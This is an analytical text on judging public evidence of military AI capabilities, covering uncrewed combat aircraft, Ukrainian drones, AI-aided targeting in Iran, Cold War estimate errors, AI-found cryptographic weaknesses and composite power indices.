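The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave high-level directions to one in flight (Stassis 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). In November several flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). A later report, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit 2026), describes a test in which a CCA launched an air-to-air missile.

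The Air Force's test aircraft carry instruments, so these events are on step 2 for its own engineers. They are closer to step 1 for outsiders who have only the announcements. By the exact formula, one successful missile launch is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95 percent. The engineers surely know much more about the missile's reliability than that one result shows, but an analyst in Beijing may not.

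In early December two CCAs of each type, the YFQ-42 and the YFQ-44, left for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, of the unit preparing the aircraft for service, who said in September that the CCAs would play a small part. He expected the exercise to include the first live demonstration of the whole chain of tasks with a CCA, and the first time CCAs joined older and newer crewed fighters in an attack on enemy air power. He thought the trust pilots gained would be as valuable as the technical results.

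The exercise could move the CCAs to step 3 if the opposing force is free to surprise them, and to step 4 if it jams their links. But four aircraft are too few to show how pilots would cope with dozens. An analyst should look for how many CCAs each pilot directed and how often the pilot had to correct them.

The drones flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for the exercise. They cannot refuel in the air, so the flight gives outsiders a rough idea of their range. The distance from Guam to Taiwan is similar, but a CCA on a combat mission would also need fuel to fight and return.

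The Air Force wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032, and it ordered production batches before seeing how the aircraft performed in a large exercise. The order is therefore better evidence of American intentions than of the aircraft's value in battle.

### Ukrainian drones that lose their link

Ukraine provides the best evidence that drones can finish an attack after jamming cuts off their signal. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot known as Mex describes hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, and says he could not have done so without AI guidance. This is a single pilot's account of one successful strike. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed, intercepted by Russian forces, in which a Ukrainian drone locks onto its target and continues after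 losing its signal. This footage deserves more weight than a manufacturer's video because it came from the Russian side.

In many of these attacks, autonomy covers only the last part of the flight. Horowitz and colleagues give the example of Ukraine's TFL-1, which can continue without a communications link once a person has chosen the target. Choosing the target would be a much harder task for the drone.

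The largest reported use is of the Hornet, an American-made attack drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 against targets inside Russia in three months, or about 110 a day. The source said most of these strikes used AI guidance and targeting. If the figures are right, the Hornet has reached step 6.

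A Russian security source quoted by the state news agency Tass partly supported this, saying that most Ukrainian drones fly autonomously on pre-programmed routes, while operators still control some of those sent against valuable targets. Both accounts suggest that most of the drones fly without a pilot at the controls. But missiles have followed programmed routes for decades, and doing so does not require the ability to recognise a target. An analyst could reasonably accept that the drones fly by themselves but rate the claim about AI targeting only C2, because it depends on one unnamed source.

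Ukraine's heavy use of the Hornet suggests that its forces think the drone is worth launching, but they have not published how many hit, and other evidence is a reason for caution. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, citing Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) interviews with Ukrainian officers, reports that when Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones against a well-defended site, about 10 usually reach it. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them.

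### AI-aided targeting in Iran

The United States used AI differently in Iran, mainly to help staff choose targets and assign weapons to them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources on one map. AI marks possible targets in satellite and drone images. A user can then select a target, compare the available aircraft or missiles, and order the strike.

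American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. This is sustained combat use, but it is better evidence that the software helps staff plan strikes quickly than that AI can find the right targets.

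One reason is that the military had identified many of the targets long before. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a list of fixed targets that the United States had compiled over decades, and says that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving ones. If most of the first day's targets came from that list, the pace depended heavily on years of human work. The later fall to between 300 and 500 targets a day (Al-Monitor, 2026) fits this explanation, but it would also fit a shortage of weapons or of targets left to hit.

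Staff numbers may be a better measure of the software's effect than a count of targets, which also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is a hundredfold reduction in staff, although comparing an exercise with a real war probably overstates the benefit of the software.

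The number of targets struck also does not show which strikes were mistakes. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Early accounts, including Albergotti's, blamed people who had failed to notice that part of a military compound had become a school. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cited three sources who told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. The Pentagon had not formally released its findings by then, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). AI's role therefore remains unclear.

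A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. An analyst would want to know how many proposed targets the human reviewers rejected and how long they spent on each. If they rejected almost none, either the proposals were very good or the reviewers were approving them without checking them properly. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that the degree of human oversight in Iran is still unclear. The only public accuracy figures are old Pentagon data, published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In those data, Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, and less than 30 percent in bad conditions, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since its 2023–24 exercises.

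### What would carry over to a great-power war

Combat tests a weapon in real weather, with tired crews, against an enemy who is trying to survive. No exercise fully reproduces these conditions. But the results also depend on the defences, distances and targets in that particular war, and all three would be different if the United States fought China over Taiwan.

Defences can change results more than a new guidance system does. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* finds that the share of Russian drones that hit their targets fell to 5 percent in some attacks, especially large ones deep inside Ukraine, and reached 66 percent on one day in August 2025. If China needed 1,000 drones to hit targets in Taiwan, it would have to launch about 1,500 at the higher rate and 20,000 at the lower. Analysts should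 therefore use a range of hit rates from combat rather than a single figure.

Unlike an FPV drone, a Hornet could cross the Taiwan Strait, so Ukraine's use of it is more relevant to Taiwan than most of the fighting at the front. Navigation over water might be a problem, though. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) explains that some Ukrainian drones find their position without satellite signals by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored images. The sea has none of these features, so a drone would need another method until it reached the coast. An exercise over water under jamming would be better evidence of whether drones can navigate the crossing than many more strikes inside Russia.

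Moving ships are harder targets than buildings. A ship travelling at 30 knots covers about 55 kilometres in an hour, so an hour after the last sighting it could be anywhere in an area of about 9,500 square kilometres (π × 55<sup>2</sup>). *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that a missile fired from very far away may need regular updates on its target after launch. China has built a full-scale model of an American aircraft carrier in a desert. Firing at the model could test whether a missile recognises a carrier, but not whether China could find one in the Pacific.

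Trevithick also quotes Senator Mike Rounds, who said in December that China had brought AI into its targeting networks much faster over the past year than Americans had imagined. Rounds sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee and may have seen classified evidence. He gave no test results, so an analyst can't place the claim on the scale.

The Iran war also left open how well Maven would work against a stronger enemy. The system depends on satellites, drones and communications links, which China could attack far more effectively than Iran could. Maven has therefore reached step 6 against a weaker enemy, but there is no public evidence that it can pass step 4 against a strong one. A large exercise in which the opposing side disabled satellites and cut data links would provide much of the missing evidence.

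Even a weapon that works well in a long war may not produce a decisive shift. Horowitz and colleagues credit drones with much of Ukraine's success in retaking 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, and with helping to reverse a year of Russian gains. But they call Ukraine's territorial gains small, and think its improving capabilities may not change the chances of a settlement.

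## Correcting for hype, bluff and concealment

Armed forces and companies choose which tests to film and which results to publish or keep secret. An analyst therefore has to ask why a piece of evidence became public and who gains if people believe it.

### When states show a capability and when they hide it

Some weapons work only while the enemy doesn't know about them. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), call these clandestine capabilities and describe the trade-off they create. A state must reveal such a weapon to get any political benefit from it, because a rival can't be deterred by something it has never heard of, but revealing it gives the rival a chance to find a counter.

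Most earlier scholars thought states had little reason to reveal these capabilities. Green and Long think states have more reason to do so in a long peacetime competition. They expect a state to signal a capability more often when the capability could be duplicated, so that losing it would matter less, and when the adversary may be unable to counter it.

The main case is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) recounts how Soviet boats at first had to sail close to American shores because their missiles had a short range. Longer-range missiles later let them roam the oceans, but they stayed near home, partly because the West had become better at finding them. The Soviet navy also preferred defence, so its retreat was only partial evidence of how well the West's secret detection methods worked.

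Holmes adds that a state can reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Complete secrecy also hurts military performance, since crews who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions tend to use it badly. Appearances can make a force seem stronger or weaker than it is. Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns on deck and looked formidable, while American ships kept better missiles out of sight in their hulls.

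Even an honest demonstration may be meant to influence a rival's budget. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes states revealing systems so that competitors waste money on countermeasures. War on the Rocks lists the unveiling of two American stealth aircraft, the B-2 and the F-117, among the successful late Cold War examples.

### Which AI capabilities are worth hiding

A stock of unpublished software flaws is the clearest case for secrecy, because the other side can repair a flaw once it knows about it. A new way to find submarines is also worth hiding, since the rival could change its patrols or use decoys. China would have good reason to show a large force of cheap drones, because Taiwan would need years to buy enough interceptors even if it knew exactly how many drones it faced, and a visible stockpile might frighten it into concessions. But China would also have good reason to hide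 the software that guides the drones, since Taiwan might learn to fool it if it knew how it worked.

Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate the risk that disclosure helps a technology spread. Secrecy has an additional value in AI research because a rival might benefit just from hearing that a problem has a solution, since it would then know where to direct its compute.

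Concealment can make a good indicator useless. In the earlier example, a sign appeared in 80 percent of breakouts and 20 percent of other situations, a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose a state preparing a breakout hides the sign three times out of four. The sign then appears in 0.80 × 0.25 = 20 percent of breakouts, so the ratio is 1 and the sign no longer helps distinguish breakouts from other situations. If the state hides it nine times out of ten, the ratio falls to 0.08 ÷ 0.20 = 0.4, and seeing the sign is weak evidence against a breakout. For cyber capabilities, an analyst should therefore prefer signs that a state can't hide without harming itself.

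### Who distorts, and in which direction

| Source | Likely distortion | What would be more believable |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Exaggerate both the threat and their product | Advice that some customers don't need the product |
| Armed services seeking funds | Exaggerate the rival's strength and what the new weapon will do | An admission that the weapon failed a test |
| Governments seeking deterrence | Exaggerate their own strength | Complaints by their own officers |
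| Governments protecting a secret weapon | Understate their own strength | Changes in how they protect themselves |
| AI developers | Either direction, depending on the audience | Outside tests with access to internal models |
| Analysts of threats | Exaggerate the rival's strength | A published record of their past forecasts |

Developers' claims are the hardest to correct for. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to persuade investors that they are growing fast and governments that their models are safe enough. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the most powerful cyber features to trusted testers. The announcement was both a safety warning and an advertisement for the model. Developers may also stress or play down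 danger depending on whether they want or fear regulation.

Analysts can exaggerate without meaning to deceive. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff explains that American intelligence officers leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought preparing too much was safer than underestimating a threat, which might bring defeat. Analysts also have a career incentive to exaggerate, since an office that watches a threat may lose staff if the threat turns out to be small.

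### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The Soviets never fielded more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers.

Some of the error came from a fly-past at the 1955 Soviet Aviation Day, which made the bomber fleet look larger than it was. More came in 1956, when analysts counted the bombers in a U-2 spy plane's photographs of one airfield and scaled the number up to account for other airfields, although the whole fleet was at the one they had counted.

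The rest came from inference. Garthoff blames limited information about Soviet aircraft development and mistaken assumptions about what the Soviet air force would need. The tanker estimates show this best. In 1954 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union, whose air force had no experience of refuelling in flight, to have 850 tankers by 1959, but it acquired about 70.

The CIA at first accepted the Air Force's projections. It then studied the aircraft factories, using photographs from later U-2 flights and other technical intelligence, and by 1958 the gap had disappeared from the estimates. The factories were better evidence than the fly-past because Soviet officials had not arranged them for foreign visitors and their size limited how many bombers they could build.

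### The missile gap

American estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles were fairly accurate until 1957, with the first missiles expected to be operational in 1960 or 1961. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Garthoff calls the American reaction "somewhat panicked". The test and the launch showed that Soviet engineers could build a long-range rocket, but they did not show that factories were producing hundreds.

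| Estimate | Missiles expected | Actual number | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| National estimate, December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 | 125 times |
| National estimate, August 1960 | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | About 209 | 3.3 times |
| National estimate, June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 | 1.9 times |
| Air Force, June 1961 | Up to 1,150 by mid-1965 | 209 | 5.5 times |

The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, gave the highest figures. Army and Navy intelligence gave the lowest and came closest to the truth, but those services competed with the Air Force for money, so they also had a reason to prefer low figures.

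The agencies even drew opposite conclusions from a long pause in Soviet missile tests in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force thought testing had stopped because the missile worked and deployment had begun, while the CIA, Army and Navy suspected technical problems. The pause alone could hardly show which view was right, since either explanation would account for it.

Satellite photographs did much to correct the American overestimate of Soviet missile strength in 1961. Soviet leaders had deployed only a handful of their bulky first intercontinental missile and were waiting for a better one. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* lists deceptive Soviet announcements, secrecy, poor collection and biased analysis among the causes of the error. It also notes that the correction exposed Nikita Khrushchev's bluff just as the Berlin crisis was nearing its peak.

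### An underestimate

An analyst who responded to these cases by dividing every alarming estimate by five would soon have produced estimates that were too low. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that American analysts in the 1960s underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile numbers. By Garthoff's figures, the Soviet force grew nearly sevenfold, from 209 launchers in 1965 to 1,450 in 1971. The Air Force had predicted that total for 1966, five years before the Soviets reached it.

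Garthoff criticises the estimates for treating Soviet plans as fixed, when American actions could change them. The United States expanded its forces partly in response to gaps that did not exist, and Soviet leaders then worked to catch up. An overestimate of Soviet strength may therefore have helped create the later threat.

The same could happen with AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking one. They also warn that hidden capabilities can cause wars. For instance, if a state enters a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its networks, both sides might expect to win.

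### Senator Rounds and China's targeting network

Rounds was discussing deterrence in the Pacific at the Reagan National Defense Forum when he claimed that AI was entering China's targeting network faster than expected. He said the same of quantum technology, and compared the network to the American Joint Fires Network, which connects sensors to weapons.

The best support for the claim is his access to secret information through the Armed Services and Intelligence Committees. The direction of the claim also fits the public evidence, since Chinese military journals concentrate on the kill chain and China created a new force for military networks in 2024. Neither shows that progress accelerated in the past year.

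The other speakers add little. According to Trevithick, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, had just expressed surprise at the "brazenness" of a Chinese test, but the test was of an anti-missile weapon in space. Horacio Rozanski, who runs Booz Allen, a contractor that specialises in AI and intelligence, was describing what is possible, not what China has built, when he said that advanced Nvidia chips could be used in weapon systems and firing networks.

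Rounds has reason to stress the threat, because his committee recommends how much the Pentagon should spend and fast Chinese progress is an argument for funding the American network. But he was also admitting that American officials had been surprised, which is slightly embarrassing for someone who oversees intelligence. Their surprise also depends on what they had forecast. If the forecast was too low, China might have beaten it and still have a poor network.

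Suppose an analyst initially sees a 30 percent chance that the network improved much faster than expected. If Rounds would make such a statement 60 percent of the time when this was true and 30 percent of the time when it was not, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the probability rises to about 46 percent. That would justify looking for American actions that require a sacrifice, such as moving carriers farther from China or diverting money from other programmes to decoys and jamming.

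### The hidden weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), dates the discoveries only to "recent months". Both companies told the US government promptly and are keeping their methods secret.

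Outsiders had some clues before then. A timeline in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) begins with a news report of 30 November that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using AI on problems that might break cryptography. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to accelerate their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to resist quantum computers. In the text quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the agency mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some systems in use, but it withheld the details. Eight technology firms, including both laboratories, endorsed the advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) without describing any discovery.

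An NSA advisory may have revealed more than the agency intended. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) noticed that the advisory told operators to look for several kinds of elliptic curve, the mathematics behind much of today's encryption, but not for RSA, an older method. The NSA also accepted a combination of old and new methods that it had previously advised against. Valsorda concluded that the common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

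Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced. Earlier NSA guidance had already recommended the same alternatives, so he would expect to see them with or without a new attack. That puts the list's likelihood ratio close to 1. The timing also has an ordinary explanation. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January.

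Hurst's point about the list doesn't explain why the NSA changed its mind about combined methods, so that change is probably the better clue. But the agency has changed course before. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steve Bellovin recalls that in 2015 the NSA advised organisations not to spend much on adopting elliptic curves if they hadn't already, citing the coming move to quantum-resistant methods. The December statement confirmed that the government's warning referred to the two companies' discoveries, but it named no algorithms, so Valsorda's conclusion about the curves remains unconfirmed.

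Matthew Prince, the head of the internet security company Cloudflare, gave a more alarming warning than the NSA, telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) notes that Prince later backed down and told them to follow the NSA's guidelines. Prince had been briefed, so his warning deserved some weight, but an analyst should have discounted the part about RSA, which the NSA still accepted as a stopgap.

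The clues gave outsiders about five days' notice of the announcement but no notice of the discovery, which had happened earlier. A state that wanted to exploit such a weakness would presumably stay silent for longer. A company's openness about a harmless discovery also doesn't show that it would be equally open about a dangerous one. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave a detailed description of an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme, but the finding affected no production systems.

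A watch list for China could include ministries abruptly abandoning an encryption method that public standards still recommend. This sign has now lost most of its value for the methods covered by the NSA's warning, because everyone has a public reason to replace them. An event in Tsai's account could mislead in the same way. Hours after the warning, the owners of four Bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year moved their coins to safer addresses, but they may simply have been reacting to the news.

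### Costly signals and a record of bias

A costly signal is an action that would not be worth taking if the claim behind it were false. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, instead of several years later. Their promise is stronger evidence than the announcement alone, and the evidence will be stronger still once they have made the move. Outsiders can check part of it by connecting to a company's public servers and seeing which encryption method they use.

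Costly actions show what an actor believes, but the belief may be wrong. The US Air Force built more than 2,500 bombers in response to the supposed Soviet threat. A Soviet analyst could have inferred that Americans were sincerely worried, but not that the bomber gap existed. Analysts also have to ask how the actor would know. The NSA had heard directly from the companies that found the weaknesses, whereas the Air Force was relying largely on its own assumptions.

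The next correction is to seek evidence that the source did not choose to release. For a drone swarm shown on Chinese television, this could be a satellite photograph of the test range showing how many drones crashed. The analyst should check that the source couldn't have staged this evidence too.

Each entry in the watch list should also record its source's expected bias next to the reliability grade. The entry for Rounds might read "probably too high; helps set the defence budget; may have seen secret evidence; gave no data". Analysts should write this before deciding whether to believe the claim, because it is easy to find a motive for any source whose conclusion they dislike.

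Once the outcome is known, the analyst can also record the size of the error. The Air Force's June 1961 forecast was 5.5 times too high for 1965, and the national estimate made the same month was 1.9 times too high for 1964. These records help the analyst compare sources, but the later underestimate shows why they shouldn't be turned into a fixed discount. Most people who estimate China's military AI have no track record yet, so the analyst should widen the range around their figures in both directions.

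## Using composite AI and power indices

An analyst may have to tell a minister which side is ahead using a watch list with dozens of uncertain entries. A composite index scales, weights and adds several measures to produce a single score. Universities, think tanks and news companies publish such indices for AI and for national power, and journalists often treat a change in the score as a change in the military balance.

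### How to build an index

The builder first chooses measures, such as compute, talent and drone output. These come in different units, so the next step is to put them on a common scale. Lowy Institute's *What is Power?* describes how the institute, an Australian think tank, does this by comparing each country with the best and worst performers:

score = (country's value − worst value) ÷ (best value − worst value) × 100.

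If the largest navy has 200 ships and the smallest has none, a navy with 100 ships scores 50. If the largest then grows to 250 ships, the 100-ship navy's score falls to 40. This scoring suits a relative quantity such as the military balance, but it doesn't show whether a navy has enough ships for a particular task.

The builder then multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights add up to 1 and express a judgement about how much each measure matters. In this invented example, the same two countries swap places when the weights change:

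| | Compute | Talent | Drone output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A's scores | 90 | 70 | 10 | |
| Country B's scores | 20 | 65 | 95 | |
| First set of weights | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | A 68, B 48.5 |
| Second set of weights | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | A 44, B 71 |

With the weight of talent fixed at 0.3, A leads whenever the weight of compute is above about 0.37. Two analysts who agree on every fact about A and B could therefore disagree about which is ahead.

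### Two AI indices

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the Global AI Vibrancy Tool. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) describes a version that compares 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups. Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024) lists the groups as research and development, infrastructure, the economy, education, government policy, public opinion, diversity and the responsible use of AI. A panel of experts chose the weights, but users can change them.

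In November 2024, Stanford HAI ranked the United States first "by a significant margin", with China second. After Stanford revised its ranking tool a year later, the United States scored about 79 and China about 37. In its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI promises another update by the end of 2026.

The British news company Tortoise Media launched its Global AI Index in 2019. The 2024 edition ranked 83 countries on 122 indicators, which cover talent, infrastructure, operating environment, research, development, commercial activity and government strategy. The United States came first, China second and Singapore third.

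### Two power indices

Lowy's Asia Power Index ranks 27 countries and territories on 131 indicators. Economic capability and military capability each account for 17.5 percent of the overall score, and economic relationships account for 15 percent. Resilience, future resources, defence networks, diplomatic influence and cultural influence account for 10 percent each.

The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) is older and simpler. It comes from the Correlates of War project, in which political scientists collect data on wars since 1816. CINC averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. In 2016, the last year in the current version, China had about 23 percent of the world's capability and the United States about 13 percent.

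### Lowy's 2026 finding

The Lowy Institute released the latest edition of its Asia Power Index on 22 November 2026. The United States scored 78.9 and China 73.6, the smallest American lead since the index began in 2018, according to the Lowy Institute's *United States* (2026). *China closes military gap with US, reshaping balance of power in Asia* (Ng, 2026) puts the gap at 5.3 points, down from 6.7 in 2025. Although its headline refers to a military gap, those figures measure overall power.

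The military gap is much larger but also at a record low, according to Shen (2026) in *China narrows US lead in Asia power index*. The Russian state news agency Sputnik gives the 2026 military scores as 87.4 for the United States and 72.1 for China, a gap of 15.3 points. *Asia Power Index 2025 Key Findings Report* (Patton and Sato, 2025) gives the 2025 scores as 88.9 and 70.6, a gap of 18.3 points.

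Multiplying the change in each gap by its weight gives that gap's contribution to the change in the overall lead. A negative lead means China is ahead.

| Measure | US lead, 2025 | US lead, 2026 | Effect on overall US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military capability | 18.3 | 15.3 | −0.5 |
| Diplomatic influence | −15.0 | −21.7 | −0.7 |
| Economic capability | 1.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Economic relationships | −38.8 | −33.8 | +0.8 |

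The other four measures account for the remaining 0.8-point fall. Diplomacy therefore reduced the American lead more than military change did. Lowy's researchers attribute the narrower overall gap more to American mistakes than to Chinese advances. In the military measure, however, both countries contributed equally, as China's score rose by 1.5 points and the American score fell by 1.5.

None of the 22 military indicators in the 2025 edition mentions AI or drones. They combine counts of equipment, such as tanks, submarines, fighter aircraft and missile launchers, with expert opinions on subjects such as training and command. AI could indirectly affect those opinions, but Lowy does not publish how much it did. The lost American missiles probably also affected the 2026 score through expert opinions, since the 2025 list counts launchers and launch cells but not the missiles available to fill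 them.

Cyber capability is the military indicator closest to AI. Lowy Institute's *Signature capabilities* gives it 0.44 percent of the whole index, which is 2.5 percent of the military score. If a sudden advance raised China's cyber score from 60 to 100, its military score would rise by one point and its overall score by less than 0.2. Lowy also averages its expert surveys over two years, so only half of that rise would appear in the first year. A cyber advance that changed what China could do in a war would therefore affect the index less than the ordinary changes of 2026.

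### What the indices measure

An AI index can be a good measure of what it is named for and a poor measure of military power. "Vibrancy" fairly describes Stanford's mix of research, investment, education and public attitudes. But one of its indicators is the number of AI laws a country has passed, so a parliament could raise its country's score without improving any model or weapon. Singapore's third place in the Tortoise index is likewise little evidence of its ability to win a war.

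Lowy defines power as the capacity to influence other states and the course of events, so its index includes tourism and foreign aid, which would do little to help a Chinese army cross the Taiwan Strait. The most relevant part of the index may be military posture in Asia, which covers how quickly forces could deploy and how long they could stay, but it makes up only 10 percent of the military score. Lowy Institute's *China* (2026) rates China ahead of the United States at deploying force quickly and at scale in the Pacific, even though the United States still leads by 15 points in the military score.

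Lowy's closest measure of computing power is the number of machines a country has in the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Lowy Institute's *Supercomputers* gives this count a weight of 0.44 percent in the index and classes it under economic capability. MacSurfer's *China making 'quite significant' strides in supercomputing* reports that Hervé Lemahieu, who designed the index's method, described supercomputers as a proxy for AI and other new technologies. China then had 227 of the 500 machines, but its computing centres have since largely stopped submitting their newest ones, so its count can fall while its compute grows. The list also ranks machines by 64-bit speed, which is a poor guide to AI compute.

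### Agreement with other measures

Power indices can rank the same countries differently, which suggests they don't all measure the same thing. Lowy's 2025 edition puts China well ahead of Russia on conventional military strength, with 70.6 points to 55.4. But India TV's *Global Firepower rankings cement India supremacy, Pakistan slides further down* (2026) reports a ranking based on more than 60 factors that puts Russia second and China third.

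The AI rankings differ even more. The United States leads in the Stanford and Tortoise indices, whereas Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) puts China first and the United States tenth. Fierce Network accepts that the United States dominates leading models and compute, but its index measures which countries can turn AI into productive economic capability and keep control of the infrastructure.

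The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) tracks the most-cited 10 percent of research papers. The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* reports that China has a "high monopoly risk" lead in four AI technologies. In each, China publishes more than three times as much of that research as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the ten leading institutions. ASPI acknowledges the limits of its data, which The Strategist describes as a measure of research performance and not of overall technological strength.

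These results are compatible, since China could lead in influential papers and in factory use of AI while the United States leads in compute and the best models. The disagreement is a problem only for someone who wants to know which country is ahead in AI overall. Agreement between indices can also mislead. The Stanford and Tortoise indices both rely on data about research, investment and talent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

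### Predicting disputes and wars

A measure of power should also help predict who wins. The political scientist Michael Beckley tested this in *The Power of Nations* (2018) and concluded that gross totals, including gross domestic product (GDP) and CINC, often predict the wrong winner because they don't subtract the resources a country uses at home. A large population produces a lot, but the state also has to feed, police and protect it, and an inefficient economy uses more resources to produce the same goods. This may leave little for competing with other states. China had a larger economy than Britain when the First Opium War began in 1839, but lost badly.

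Beckley proposed a rough measure of net resources:

power = GDP × GDP per person.

Beckley's formula multiplies GDP, which represents size, by GDP per person, which represents efficiency. He found that it predicted the winners of past disputes and wars better than GDP or CINC did. It also reflected the late Cold War balance more accurately than CINC, which ranked the Soviet Union above the United States. Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel found in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019) that CINC scores predicted the outcomes of disputes barely better than guessing. Lowy now uses Beckley's formula alongside ordinary GDP in its forecasts of economic resources in 2035.

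One reply is that costs matter, but multiplying GDP by GDP per person is a strange way to deduct them. In *Bread Before Guns or Butter* (2020), Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz instead subtract the cost of keeping the population at subsistence. This can change which country ranks higher. Suppose country C has a GDP of $10 trillion and a billion people, while D has $8 trillion and 200 million people. By Beckley's formula, D is 3.2 times as powerful as C, because D's GDP per person is $40,000 and C's is $10,000. But if subsistence costs $1,000 a person, C has $9 trillion left and D has $7.8 trillion, so C ranks higher.

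Subtraction probably understates C's costs, because a modern state must provide far more than subsistence to remain stable, while multiplication probably overstates them, because it counts any additional person who produces nothing as a loss of power, even one who could serve in the army. The historical test cannot fully settle the matter. States tend to avoid wars they expect to lose, so the recorded wars are disproportionately close contests, whose winners would be hard to predict from any measure of resources.

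Beckley's main point, that net resources measure power better than gross resources, still applies to AI because most commercial compute is already in use. The Stanford and Tortoise AI indices have no record of prediction comparable to that of Beckley's measure, since no two great powers have fought a war since the indices were first published.

### When adding hides a missing link

Adding scores assumes that strength in one measure can make up for weakness in another, which is reasonable when the things measured are substitutes. For example, a laboratory short of Huawei chips can use smuggled Nvidia chips, so an analyst can convert both to H100-equivalents and add them.

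It makes much less sense for things that a force needs together. If all of country A's drone factories closed, its total under the first set of weights would fall only from 68 to 66. A would still appear well ahead of B, although it could no longer build drones.

For a capability that needs every part, the lowest score is a better guide. But a 10 for drones and a 20 for compute are hard to compare, so it helps to measure each part against what a particular plan requires. Suppose a plan to overwhelm Taiwan's defences needs 20,000 long-range drones and 40 trained launch units, and China has 15,000 drones and 10 units. China has 75 percent of the drones it needs but only 25 percent of the units, so it can carry out about a quarter of the plan, and buying more drones would not help. However, one wrong figure can determine the result with this method. If the analyst had missed 10 launch units,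 China could actually carry out about half the plan.

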